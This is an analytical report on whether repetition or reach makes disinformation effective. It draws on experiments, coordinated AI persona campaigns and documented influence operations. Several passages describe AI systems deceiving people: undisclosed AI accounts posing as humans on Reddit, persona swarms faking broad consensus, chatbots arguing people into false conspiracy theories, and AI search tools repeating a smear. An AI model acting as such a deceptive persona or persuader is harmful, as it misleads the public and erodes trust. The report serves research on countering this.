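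Other research suggests that many people don't discount shared sources unless prompted. *Social influence and informational independence* reports a preregistered study of 200 people who ignored whether their sources were independent. Connor Desai and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which only 23% of participants consistently preferred independent sources. The title of an earlier paper by Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2022) gives the likely condition for independence to matter: *Source independence affects argument persuasiveness when the relevance is clear*. Open Forum's *Breaking the "illusion of consensus"* describes an experiment in which the illusion shrank when researchers told people how the original sources had used evidence to reach their conclusions. Social media posts rarely include that information.

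### One witness or three

The experiments on consensus mostly changed who the experts were, without comparing one messenger with several. Research on eyewitness memory does so directly. *Experimental and meta-analytic evidence that source variability of misinformation does not increase...* (O’Donnell, Chan and colleagues, 2023) varied the number of repeats and the number of witnesses separately.

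In their first experiment, 267 students watched a 20-minute bank robbery from a television drama and then read three interviews with supposed witnesses. The interviews contained false details, such as the wrong name for the bank. Each false detail appeared either once or three times, and the interviews came from either one witness or three. Afterwards, the students chose between the true detail and the false one, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

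Participants were right about 56% of the details that the interviews had misreported once, and 46% of those misreported three times. The number of witnesses made no detectable difference, with 49% correct after one witness and 52% after three. The researchers also replaced the transcripts with videos of three actresses who looked and sounded different, in case readers had not noticed the witnesses' code numbers. With the videos, accuracy was 58% for one witness and 57% for three.

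The team also combined the available results and found that repetition had an average effect of 0.38 standard deviations across 19 results, while the number of sources had an effect of −0.01 across eight. All eight came from these two experiments and one earlier study by an overlapping team. The plausible range for the effect of extra sources is −0.18 to 0.15. The upper end is close to the 0.17 that Ye and colleagues estimated for repeating news headlines, so extra sources could still have a small effect that matters in a large campaign.

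Truth ratings show a similar pattern. In experiments, repetition raises belief whether the repeated claims come from one source or several, and whether or not the wording changes.

### Why the results differ

The table compares the main experiments.

| Experiment | What people saw | What they judged | Did different sources add anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaver and colleagues | Three comments from one person or three people | How popular an opinion was | Yes, somewhat |
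| Yousif and colleagues, economy | Four articles citing one expert or four | Whether growth would continue | No detectable difference |
| Yousif and colleagues, bear | Four articles citing one witness or four | Whether a bear had appeared | Yes, a great deal |
| Connor Desai and colleagues | Ten posts citing one expert or ten | Whether modified crops were a good or bad idea | Not by the fourth post, but yes after more |
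| O’Donnell and colleagues | Three interviews with one witness or three | What had happened in a video | No detectable difference |

The studies probably disagree partly because their tasks differed. Someone trying to remember a bank's name can choose whichever name feels familiar, without thinking about who mentioned it. When the question is about popular opinion, the number of people who expressed a view is relevant. The number of exposures may matter too, because O’Donnell and colleagues stopped at three witnesses, and Connor Desai and colleagues found no difference by the fourth post.

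Readers also have to notice the sources, though Yousif and colleagues' results show that noticing them isn't enough. Weaver and colleagues cite a 1978 experiment in which people read pairs of names and character traits. Those who saw 16 pairs could tell one person described repeatedly from several people described once each, but those who saw 64 tended to confuse the two. A busy feed is more like the longer list, so readers may sometimes mistake one persistent account for several people. In that case, the operator gains less from creating extra accounts.

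Finally, several people often give several reasons, and the reasons themselves may persuade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions. The number of accurate claims was a weaker predictor. The researchers couldn't tell whether each claim added a little or whether making more claims raised the chance that one would appeal to the listener. If most of the persuasive effect comes from the reasons, a single account that keeps finding new arguments could be as persuasive as several accounts that repeat one.

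Different sources therefore seem to matter in some settings, but these experiments don't show a threshold. In Connor Desai and colleagues' study, agreement had already risen by the fourth post, so participants didn't need to see seven or ten experts before responding.

### One operator, many personas

Schroeder and colleagues warn about "swarms", which they define as coordinated AI personas that remember past exchanges, adapt to responses as they arrive, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. These personas could introduce the same story into several communities and like one another's posts, which would make support for it look broad and independent.

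Schroeder and colleagues call the result synthetic consensus. They argue that people adjust their opinions to what their peers seem to think, often more than to evidence, and may then pass the claim on. Varied wording would also help the operator avoid detection, since platforms often look for accounts that behave too much alike.

*How Far Did They Go?* (2026) describes an experiment in which University of Zurich researchers ran 34 undisclosed AI accounts on a Reddit debating forum between November 2024 and March 2025. The accounts posted more than 1,500 comments, some under invented identities, and the researchers told the moderators only after the experiment had ended. The experiment shows that AI personas can take part in real discussions for months, but it doesn't show that several personas persuade more than one.

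On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, four accounts produced 32.4% of all comments. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) concludes from several signs of coordination that one person controlled them. Yet comments from the same account varied more than was typical on the site, so a search for repetitive wording could have missed these accounts. Here too, the evidence is about disguising a single source rather than persuading people, since the site was built for AI agents.

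#### Experiments with several AI agents

*Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of persuasion. In the study, 94 people discussed two social issues with one, three or five AI agents, and the arguments were the same however many agents presented them. Participants moved further towards the agents' position when there were several agents, and many described a pressure to fit in.

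Five agents had no more effect than three. In the five-agent group, more people rejected the arguments and moved further away from the agents' position. With only about 30 people per condition, the exact numbers are uncertain, but the results suggest that adding agents soon stops increasing persuasion and may start to reduce it.

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) also found that influence did not rise steadily with the number of AI advisers. Its 348 participants received advice from one, three or five advisers on predictions such as whether a stranger earned more than $50,000 a year. When the advisers largely agreed, people relied on them too much, and a single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform.

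Dissent also mattered in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), where people changed their attitudes more after watching a second AI agent accept an argument than after watching it hold out. On eating habits, watching the agent hold out left people less persuaded than having no second agent, so some of the gap came from its resistance. A campaign can make its personas agree with one another, but real users who disagree in the replies may spoil the effect.

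*Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026) put 127 people in group chats with three AI agents. On factual questions, opinions changed fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed the participant from the start. Effects were smaller and less consistent on questions of value. The study had no single-agent condition, and three opposing agents presumably produced more opposing messages than one would, so it can't separate the effect of more voices from the effect of repetition. Some participants thought the agents sounded scripted, suspected coordination and became more attached to their original view.

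These experiments may understate the influence of hidden AI personas. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people were less willing to adopt suggestions from partners they believed to be AI, although this reluctance weakened when AI agents made up more of the group. Personas that pass as human would not face this reluctance. But the experiments may also overstate the danger, because participants had agreed to read and answer the agents, whereas social media users can scroll past them.

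#### What remains a forecast

Nobody has shown that thousands of coordinated personas can change what a population believes. Schroeder and colleagues describe the harms as "conditional claims" and expect weaker effects where platforms don't reward coordinated posting. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which considers the risk in Africa, likewise calls the infiltration of online communities "a plausible scenario". It suggests that operators could make personas look like members of a reader's own ethnic, religious or regional group.

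It is also unclear whether personas could build the kind of close ties that seemed to matter in the coupon experiment. The experiments with AI agents were too short to test this.

Song and colleagues found that five agents persuaded people no more than three did. If this holds on social media, a large swarm would be more useful for reaching new people than for targeting the same people with more personas. An operator with 3,000 personas, for example, would probably change more minds by placing three in each of 1,000 communities than by putting all of them in one.

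## What have AI-generated campaigns achieved, and with how many exposures?

In experiments, AI can change people's beliefs in one sitting. There is much less evidence from real campaigns. Investigators often know how much material an operator produced and sometimes how many views it received. They seldom know how many people those views represent, how often each person saw the same claim, or whether anyone believed it.

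### The effect of one exposure

In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) ran an early test with GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Americans read either articles by real foreign propagandists or articles GPT-3 had written to make the same points. Among people who read no article, 24.4% agreed with the propaganda's main claim, compared with 47.4% of those who read an original article and 43.5% of those who read an AI-written one. One AI-written article therefore raised agreement by about 19 percentage points, though the survey didn't test whether the effect lasted.

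Newer experiments test conversations with chatbots. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory by text, and the participant rated their belief again. The researchers' automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false.

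| Chatbot | Average change when it argued for the theory | Average change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |

A fifth model, GPT-5.2, usually refused to promote the theory or argued against it, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince.

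In the first experiment, belief started at 55 on average, so a rise of 13.6 points left the typical participant leaning towards the theory without being sure. Only 7% moved 40 points or more towards it, while 16% moved that far away when the chatbot argued against it. The results apply only to people who were initially undecided. There was no control group that talked about something else, because earlier studies with this method had found almost no change in such groups.

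A second chatbot easily reversed the new beliefs by rebutting each of the first one's false claims straight after the conversation. Belief in the first experiment then fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below where it had started. With standard GPT-4o, it ended 3.2 points below. But these conditions were close to ideal for a correction, and few people who see a false post get a point-by-point rebuttal within minutes. Because the researchers corrected everyone so quickly, they also couldn't find out how long the false beliefs would have lasted.

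Believing a theory also did little to make people spread it. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. After Claude or Grok had argued for a theory, the proportion willing to share a post supporting it rose by about nine percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance. When chatbots argued against a theory, the proportion fell by 23.9 points. If real users behave the same way, an operator can't rely on the people it persuades to spread the theory, and has to deliver most of the exposures itself.

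### Why a conversation is not like a post

A conversation counts as one exposure, but in each one the chatbot made about a dozen checkable factual claims about the theory and answered the participant's doubts as they came up. Participants had also agreed to read and reply, while someone scrolling through a feed may look at a post for a second or two.

In Pennycook and colleagues' experiment, an earlier look at a fake headline raised its accuracy rating by 0.12 points on a four-point scale, or 4% of the range. The chatbot without safeguards had a much larger effect, moving belief by almost 14% of the range, though the comparison is rough because the scales and claims differ. The type of exposure also mattered in a 2025 meta-analysis described by Tadepalli (2026) in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*. Results varied widely across its seven studies, and much of the variation depended on the model,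 the topic, and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message.

A metric that gives a conversation the same weight as a half-read post would therefore be badly wrong, whether it counts reach or repeats. For conversations, the results also favour reach. If the participants who talked to Claude started near 55, as people did in the first experiment, their average belief could rise by only about 45 points. One conversation raised it by 23, so a second could add about 22 at most. An operator who can hold two conversations with undecided people would do better to talk to two people once each than to one person twice.

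But the operator first has to get people to talk. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, told reporters in 2024 that AI helps operators write more and translate better but doesn't solve their main problem, distribution. Without a credible way to put content in front of people, he said, "you're going to struggle getting it across" (Michigan Public, 2024). The campaigns that investigators documented in 2026 still relied mostly on articles, posts, videos and adverts.

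### The operations OpenAI exposed in October 2026

OpenAI calls the Russian operation it described that month "Dark Clark" and the Iranian one "Bogus Bylines". Neither resembles an automated flood of social media posts. The Russian operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign content, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Their fake research centre published a good deal of original work by local staff who didn't know they were working for Russians, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026).

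The story that travelled furthest began with a forged email. The operators said they had posed as an education authority in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), a Peruvian outlet reported on one such event, a Polish outlet picked it up, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country.

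OpenAI considers this the widest-reaching operation it has found, because a politician responded in public. That response shows that the story reached Poland, but not how many people read it or how many saw it twice. Most of the claims about impact come from the operators' own memos, which were meant to please their bosses. OpenAI found that the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

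The Iranian operators invented seven authors and placed almost 100 articles under their names. OpenAI counted the articles, but only the outlets know how many people read them. NBC News, cited by NPR, counted at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors in a single outlet, Middle East Monitor. A regular reader there could have met the operation's message many times, from what looked like four independent writers. According to complex contagion theory, this pattern is a risk, though nobody has shown how many such readers there were. The same operators also posted batches of AI-written comments, which drew little engagement.

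OpenAI has exposed 30 covert operations in two and a half years. Bot Mutiny reports that those that placed material in real news media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. An operator may therefore gain more by getting one article accepted by an editor than by adding many fake accounts.

#### Operations with better numbers

OpenAI has published more detailed counts for some less successful operations. One ran a news brand called Newstop Africa, with an AI newsreader. Its YouTube channel had about 255,000 views across 50 videos, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had re-shared them. If nobody watched a video twice, the channel had between 5,100 viewers, who each watched all 50 videos, and 255,000 viewers, who each watched one. That puts frequency between 1 and 50 views per viewer, which is too wide a range to be useful.

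Operators can generate some of their own views and engagement. In another operation, posts from the main X account typically received around 10,000 views each, but the network had written many of the comments itself, so OpenAI treats all the engagement figures with caution. A third operation tried to flood comment sections, but none of the comments OpenAI identified got more than single-digit likes, replies or shares, and most got none.

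### Clips watched by bots

In October 2026, Bloomberg reported that Russian operators were using bots to inflate the view counts of false posts about celebrities and Democratic candidates before the US midterm elections. AI-made clips of Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts, Cher and others attacking Democrats began appearing on X in early September, according to the passage quoted in Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026). Some of the clips urged people to join a campaign called #AllDemocratsAreCriminals.

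X supplies the view counts for these clips, and the bots make them unreliable even as a measure of impressions. Suppose a clip shows a million views, of which 100,000 come from people who each watched it once and 900,000 come from bots. Nobody outside X can tell how many of the views are human. If X doesn't recognise the bots either, its internal figures will be wrong in a way that depends on how the operator runs them:

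- With 900,000 bot accounts that each watch once, reach appears to be a million instead of 100,000. Frequency correctly stays at one.
- With 1,000 bot accounts that each watch 900 times, reach appears to be 101,000, which is nearly right. Frequency appears to be almost ten, although every human viewer watched once.

Switching a metric from reach to re-exposure therefore wouldn't protect it from manipulation. An operator who wanted to look dangerous could inflate either number, using a different kind of bot for each. The Dark Clark memos suggest that some operators do want to look effective, at least to the people who pay them.

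### Nearly identical videos

*Paid actors, AI writing* (Tani, 2026) describes "ghost creators", a video business that uses paid actors and AI-written scripts to make sensational attacks on Democrats. Semafor, which published the story, says the videos are nearly identical and reach "millions of viewers", which comes closer to the kind of repetition that might matter. The creators seem to be motivated by money, and sensational videos aren't always false, so some of this output may not be disinformation.

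A person who watches four videos in which different actors deliver nearly the same script has had four exposures from four apparent sources. O'Donnell and colleagues' eyewitness experiments suggest that changing the actor would add little to the effect of repetition, but Connor Desai and colleagues found that new experts kept raising agreement after the fourth post. Determining which result applies would require knowing how many versions viewers see, which view counts don't show.

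### An advertising campaign with 533 million exposures

Advertising leaves better records, because platforms publish the reach of some adverts. *Manufacturing the “Great Replacement”* (Jones and Dsouza, 2026) documents a covert campaign that began in October 2023 and was still advertising three years later. It targeted 30 countries, mostly in Europe. Much of its European material promoted the racist conspiracy theory that immigration is a deliberate plot to replace Europe's white population, and presented Qatar as the hidden organiser. Some of the material, including parody songs, was AI-generated, but the campaign also paid for ordinary adverts and billboards.

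Jones and Dsouza put the recorded total at 533 million exposures. They are open about the fact that this mixes different kinds of count:

| Material | Recorded audience | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,473 Facebook adverts | 94.7 million | Reach |
| Adverts on 17 pages covered by a commercial tracker | 262 million | Impressions |
| 189 YouTube videos | 132 million | Views |
| 359 TikTok adverts | 72.2 million | Reach |
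| 105 videos on one TikTok account | 5.6 million | Views |

Dividing 262 million impressions by a reach of 94.7 million gives a simple estimate of about 2.8 exposures per person on Facebook. This assumes that the 17 pages were on Facebook, and the two figures cover different sets of adverts. The true frequency was higher if the tracker covered only some of the adverts in the reach figure, but may have been lower if it picked up adverts missing from Facebook's archive.

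The published total allows another estimate of frequency. The figures in the table add up to 566.5 million, about 33 million more than Jones and Dsouza's total. Jones and Dsouza may have left out the reach of adverts on the 17 pages to avoid counting those adverts twice. If so, the adverts had a reach of about 33 million and 262 million impressions, a frequency of about eight. This estimate depends on a guess about how they built the total, and adverts missing from the archive would make it too high.

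Both estimates also probably understate how much of the campaign each person saw. Platforms report reach for each advert, so adding those figures together counts a person once for every advert they saw. With 1,473 adverts, the error could be large, and the number of different people reached was probably well below 94.7 million.

Even a perfect count of adverts per person wouldn't show how often anyone saw the same claim, because the campaign had several targets. It attacked Qatar and Muslim migrants in Europe, and Iran and Hezbollah in Lebanon. A person with eight exposures might have seen one claim eight times or several claims once or twice each. The truth-rating experiments measured only repeats of the same claim.

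The tracker estimated spending of $1.59 million on the 262 million impressions, or about 0.6 cents each, so an eighth exposure for somebody already reached is cheap. More than 7,500 people took action by signing a petition that the campaign ran in the name of a fake human rights organisation, but some of them may have agreed with the petition before they saw any advert.

### Does more output mean more influence?

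Operators of influence campaigns now produce more content. DiResta describes Iranian state propagandists who used Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns, and a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, who used it to mass-produce articles. *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) analysed posts about the 2024 US presidential election and found increasing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity. DiResta cautions that this growth in production does not show whether the campaigns influence public opinion.

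The amount of content a campaign produces is a poor guide even to how often people see it. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that some AI-generated posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. Operators with links to Russia set up a convincing research institute with ChatGPT's help, with papers, an index and real experts who had never agreed to be listed. Even so, its posts reached few people, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*. A metric that counted documents or posts would rank this operation far too high.

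Tadepalli goes further than DiResta and finds no sign that AI's persuasive ability has carried over to the real world. In experiments, AI now persuades people better than expert humans do. Any campaign or intelligence agency can use it, so if that ability carried over, there should be signs of it by now.

One reply is that ordinary polls couldn't detect an effect of the likely size. If a campaign reaches 1% of a country's voters and makes an extra 5% of them believe a false claim, belief across the electorate rises by 0.05 percentage points. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, and reducing that to 0.05 would take nearly four million respondents. So the lack of a visible effect is weak evidence against small effects, but much better evidence against the large ones that people usually fear, such as a campaign that persuades a tenth of the electorate.

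Effects may also build up over years of exposure, and the campaign that Jones and Dsouza documented has run long enough for that to happen. But the effect of a single repeat on belief fades over weeks, so a slow build-up would need regular repeats. No one has observed such a build-up, though a null result over a few months can't rule it out. If it were observed, it would be a reason to count repeats.

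The best reply is that researchers have been looking for the wrong effect. The Clemson University study that Jackson and Hendrix discuss followed 11 invented stories about extravagant purchases by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and his wife. Each story contained a word that people had rarely used in connection with Zelenskyy, such as "Cartier" or "yacht", so the researchers could count the posts on X that mentioned both him and the word. In the week after a story appeared, an average of 8% of all posts about Zelenskyy were about it. Darren Linvill, one of the researchers, argues that shifting the conversation can matter as much as changing minds, because policymakers may mistake what people talk about for what they believe.

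This is a measured effect, and the comparable share was close to zero before each story. The share also gives a rough idea of how often people saw the story. Someone who read 50 posts about Zelenskyy that week would have seen four about the story, if their feed matched the overall mix. Most people's feeds don't match it, and a word count can include posts that mock or debunk a story. The Russians also relied on paid influencers to spread the stories, so the result shows the effect a well-distributed lie can have, whether or not AI wrote it.

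### The missing count

A claim can also reach the same person through several companies. On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated its falsehoods, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. A voter might have seen the video on social media, heard about it from a friend in a private chat, and asked an AI tool whether it was true. Those would be three exposures from three apparent sources, and the AI tool's answer might well have been the most convincing. The social network would have recorded one view, and no company would have recorded all three exposures.

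The evidence needed to compare reach with repetition is split among AI developers, platforms and survey researchers. Developers can see some of what operators produce. Platforms can see which accounts viewed which posts, but to count repeats of a claim they would have to recognise it in different words and from different actors. Survey researchers can measure belief, but they rarely know what their respondents have seen. No one appears to have combined all three kinds of record for any of these campaigns, so nobody knows how many times the same person saw the same claim, or whether the repetition affected belief.

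## Who sees the same false claims again and again?

Researchers have counted how often people encounter unreliable websites and, in one case, a Russian campaign, but they haven't counted repeats of single claims. In these studies, a very small group receives most of the exposures. Its members usually agree politically with what they see, so frequent exposure may be a result of their beliefs as well as a cause.

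### How unevenly exposure falls

In *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019) matched 16,442 Twitter accounts to US voter records and followed them from August to early December 2016. They listed 300 fake-news sites, which look like news outlets but lack normal editorial standards. To estimate what was in each person's feed, they sampled tweets from the accounts that person followed and kept those with political links. These are potential exposures, because the team couldn't tell whether anyone looked at the tweets.

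Fake-news sites supplied 5% of all potential exposures to political links, and 1% of the accounts received 80% of those potential exposures to fake news. The average account in this 1% therefore had about 400 times as many potential exposures to fake news as the average account outside it.

The gap in what people actually saw was probably smaller than the gap in what their feeds contained. The typical heavy consumer of fake news had almost 4,700 political links a day in their feed, compared with 49 for the typical panel member. Spending five seconds on each of those 4,700 links would take six and a half hours. Grinberg and colleagues also think many of the most extreme accounts were partly automated.

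After the team set these extreme accounts aside, the remaining people averaged 204 potential exposures to fake-news sites over the last month of the campaign, or about ten actual exposures if people see 5% of what is in their feeds. Nearly half of them, 7,484 people, had at least two fake-news links in their feeds. Of those, 95.6% had links from at least two fake-news sites and 56.4% from at least five. People with many exposures therefore tend to have many apparent sources too, so it is hard to separate the effect of more exposures from the effect of more sources with data like these.

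Exposure to the Russian campaign that Schroeder and colleagues mention was similarly concentrated. For *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023), Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users during the 2016 election campaign and collected posts from every account those users followed. They found about 677,000 potential exposures to posts from Russian accounts. The last two columns of the table are rough estimates based on the published percentages.

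| Respondents | Share of potential exposures | Number of people | Potential exposures per person over eight months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 70% | 15 | 32,000 |
| Next 9% | 28% | 135 | 1,400 |
| Other 90% | 2% | 1,346 | 10 |

About 63% of respondents had at least one Russian post in their feed, which puts the average frequency at around 720 exposures per person reached. Most of these people had far fewer exposures than that, while the top 1% had far more.

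Reach is a misleading measure of this campaign too. Eady and colleagues estimate that it potentially reached 32 million Americans, or 63% of US Twitter users. But outside the most exposed 10% of respondents, the people it reached had only about 17 Russian posts each in their feeds over eight months. If they saw one in twenty of the posts in their feeds, they saw fewer than one Russian post each on average, so many of the 32 million probably saw none.

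Like Jones and Dsouza's advert counts, these totals cover many different claims. They don't show how often anyone saw the same claim, so the curves from the truth-rating experiments don't apply to them directly.

### Belief as a cause of exposure

Respondents who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did. Most hadn't sought out the Russian accounts. By election day, 75–80% of exposures came through retweets, mostly by ordinary users they followed. But people choose whom to follow, and someone who follows enthusiastic Trump supporters will see what they retweet.

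Interest in politics has a similar effect. In Grinberg and colleagues' data, people with ten times as many political links in their feeds had twice the proportion of fake news among those links, and so saw 20 times as many fake-news links.

This creates a problem for any metric that treats re-exposure as a sign of persuasion. Suppose 1,000 people follow accounts that repeat a false claim, so each sees it nine times, and 90% of them already believed it. Another 9,000 people see it once, and 5% of them already believed it. Even if nobody changes their mind, a survey will find that 5% of people believe the claim after one exposure and 90% after nine. An analyst could wrongly conclude that repeated exposure greatly increases belief.

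Prior belief also leaves repetition fewer people to convert. Suppose one exposure converts 1% of those who don't yet believe the claim and nine exposures convert 30%, a curve that strongly favours repetition. The two groups above receive 9,000 exposures each, with these results:

- Among the 1,000 frequent viewers, only 100 don't yet believe the claim, so repetition gains 30 believers.
- Among the 9,000 people who see it once, 8,550 don't yet believe it, so reach gains about 86.
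- If only 5% of the frequent viewers had believed the claim beforehand, repetition would have gained 285.

The response curve is the same in all three cases. Whether repetition or reach does more harm depends on who sees the repeated claims, and that can't be determined from frequency. Repeating a claim to people who already believe it could still make them more certain or keep their belief from fading, but a count of new believers would miss these effects.

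*"Fake news" may have limited effects beyond increasing beliefs in false claims* compares Americans' web browsing in 2018 with an experiment in which some people read a false article. People who visited untrustworthy websites trusted the media less than others did, but reading a false article had no measurable effect on feelings towards the media. One explanation is that people who already distrust the media seek out untrustworthy sites.

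In the experiment, people who read a false story that the financier George Soros was sponsoring a migrant caravan rated that claim as more accurate than people who hadn't read it did. Visitors to untrustworthy sites were also more likely to believe false claims that favoured Republicans, but we can't tell from the browsing data how much of this was due to the sites. The experiment showed people only one article, so it didn't measure the effect of repeated visits. Regular visitors may also react less strongly than the average participant.

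### What the Russian posts changed

Eady and colleagues asked respondents for their views on eight political issues in April 2016 and again just before the election. They checked whether people with more Russian posts in their feeds had moved further towards Donald Trump's positions. Comparing each person's answers with their own earlier ones removes the effect of fixed differences between people, such as long-standing party loyalty.

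They found no meaningful relationship with people's positions, how far apart people thought the candidates were, or votes. They estimate that the posts changed Trump's vote by −0.18 percentage points, with a 90% range from −1.15 to 0.78. For 17 of 18 measures of opinion and perceived polarisation, they also ruled out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations.

This is good evidence against a large effect, but it doesn't rule out a small one. The limit of 0.2 is slightly above the 0.17 that Ye and colleagues estimated for the effect of repetition on belief in headlines, though political positions and truth ratings are different outcomes.

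The study by Eady and colleagues is weaker evidence against a threshold. Only about 15 respondents had tens of thousands of potential exposures, and heavy exposure was concentrated among strong Republicans, who had little room to move towards Trump. Eady and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship might have been different if other users had received the posts. They also stress that their data are observational and don't cover other platforms or Russia's alleged hacking.

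Eady and colleagues suggest that the campaign's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had worked, which fed mistrust in elections. Neither reach nor frequency measures this kind of influence.

### Election-fraud claims

Repeated false claims of widespread fraud in the 2020 US election are a useful case because belief in them lasted for years. In *Inattention and Differential Exposure*, Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues tracked the web browsing of 1,596 Americans around the 2020 election and 1,518 around the 2022 midterms. They used a language model to identify articles about election fraud and classify whether each questioned the claims.

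Again, a small group did much of the reading. In 2020, 1% of participants accounted for 29% of all views of fraud articles and 39% of views of articles that didn't question the claims. In 2022, the shares were 47% and 54%. Views were less concentrated than on Twitter, but Lavigne and colleagues counted pages people opened, while the Twitter studies counted posts that people might not have seen.

Belief in widespread fraud remained high among Trump supporters, yet only 31% of them opened an article that presented the claims without questioning them in the months around the 2020 election. Repeated reading of such articles can't explain belief among the other 69%. They may well have heard the claims elsewhere, since the researchers couldn't track social media posts, television, radio or conversation. Counting repeat exposures on any one channel would have missed much of that exposure.

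The articles people read partly matched their politics. When Biden supporters viewed articles from untrustworthy sites, 84% of those views were of articles that questioned the fraud claims, compared with 50% for Trump supporters. Participants who denied that Biden was the rightful winner were less likely to have opened an article questioning the claims (40.6%, against 48% of those who accepted the result). These figures can't show whether belief in fraud led people to avoid such articles or resulted from not reading them.

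In a separate experiment, Lavigne and colleagues randomly assigned people to read a fact-check of the fraud claims. It lowered belief in false claims by 0.20 points on a four-point scale and made people, including Trump supporters, better at telling true claims from false ones. But in 2020, after Trump supporters opened a questioning article, they opened an unquestioning one within a week 34% of the time, compared with 17% for Biden supporters.

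Lavigne and colleagues suggest that these later articles may undo the effect of the correction. If so, an exposure after a correction could matter more than the usual response curve implies, because it restores a belief that had weakened. That would be a reason to count some repeat exposures, but the browsing data don't establish that the belief returns.

### Counting the people likely to believe

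Exposure data would be more informative if analysts knew which viewers were inclined to believe what they saw. *Measuring receptivity to misinformation at scale on a social media platform* (Tokita, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) estimated this for 139 popular news articles published between November 2019 and February 2020. Professional fact-checkers rated 37 of the articles false or misleading.

For each article, the team estimated how many Twitter users in each ideological group followed someone who had shared it. They also asked about 90 Americans whether they thought the article was true. The estimated number of "receptive" users, those who were both exposed and likely to believe article *j*, is:

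*r<sub>j</sub>* = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *x<sub>ij</sub>* *p<sub>ij</sub>*

Here *x<sub>ij</sub>* is the number of exposed users in ideological group *i*, and *p<sub>ij</sub>* is the proportion of survey respondents in that group who believed the article. If an article reaches 100 liberals and 100 conservatives, and 40% of liberals and 10% of conservatives believe it, there are 50 receptive users.

The false articles had 16.5 million potential exposures, of which 5.8 million (35%) were among receptive users. The true articles had 492 million, of which 375 million (76%) were among receptive users. Most users exposed to the false articles had fairly moderate views, but the receptive ones tended to be more extreme. A simple reach figure would therefore have overstated how many people were likely to believe the false articles and made them seem more moderate than they were.

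Counting receptive exposures can overstate belief uptake, because the count includes people who already believed the claim before seeing the article. If 60% of the 5.8 million receptive exposures involved such people, at most 2.3 million could have created a new belief. The method also assumes that every follower of a sharer was exposed and that receptivity depends only on ideology.

The formula counts each user once per article, however many of their contacts shared it, so it is a weighted measure of reach. To include repetition, researchers would have to measure how *p* changes after two, three or more exposures.

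A platform that relies on a metric based on repeats could also miss most of its chance to intervene while it waits for them to build up. The average false article reached half its receptive audience within three hours and 61% within six. In simulations, making an article 75% less visible cut receptive exposure by 68% if the platform acted at once, but by 25% or less if it took more than ten hours.

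### Small effects on a very large audience

Allen, Watts and Rand's work on Facebook, mentioned earlier for its 46-fold gap, is the clearest case of reach outweighing the persuasive power of individual posts. Their method combines experiments with viewing data in three steps:

1. They measured the effect of single headlines. According to VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation*, 8,603 Americans saw either a neutral post or one of 40 false claims about vaccines. One false claim lowered intentions to get vaccinated by an average of 1.5 percentage points. Another 10,122 people took part in a similar experiment with 90 widely shared articles.
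2. They predicted the effect of headlines they hadn't tested. The best predictor was how strongly a headline implied that the vaccine harms health, whether or not it was false. Using people's ratings and language software, the team estimated effects for 13,206 links.
3. They multiplied each link's estimated effect by its audience on Facebook, added up the results and divided by the number of US users.

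The flagged links received 8.7 million views, an average of 0.037 for each of Facebook's 233 million US users. If each view lowered a user's vaccination intentions by 1.5 points, average intentions would fall by roughly 0.056 points, close to the published estimate of 0.05.

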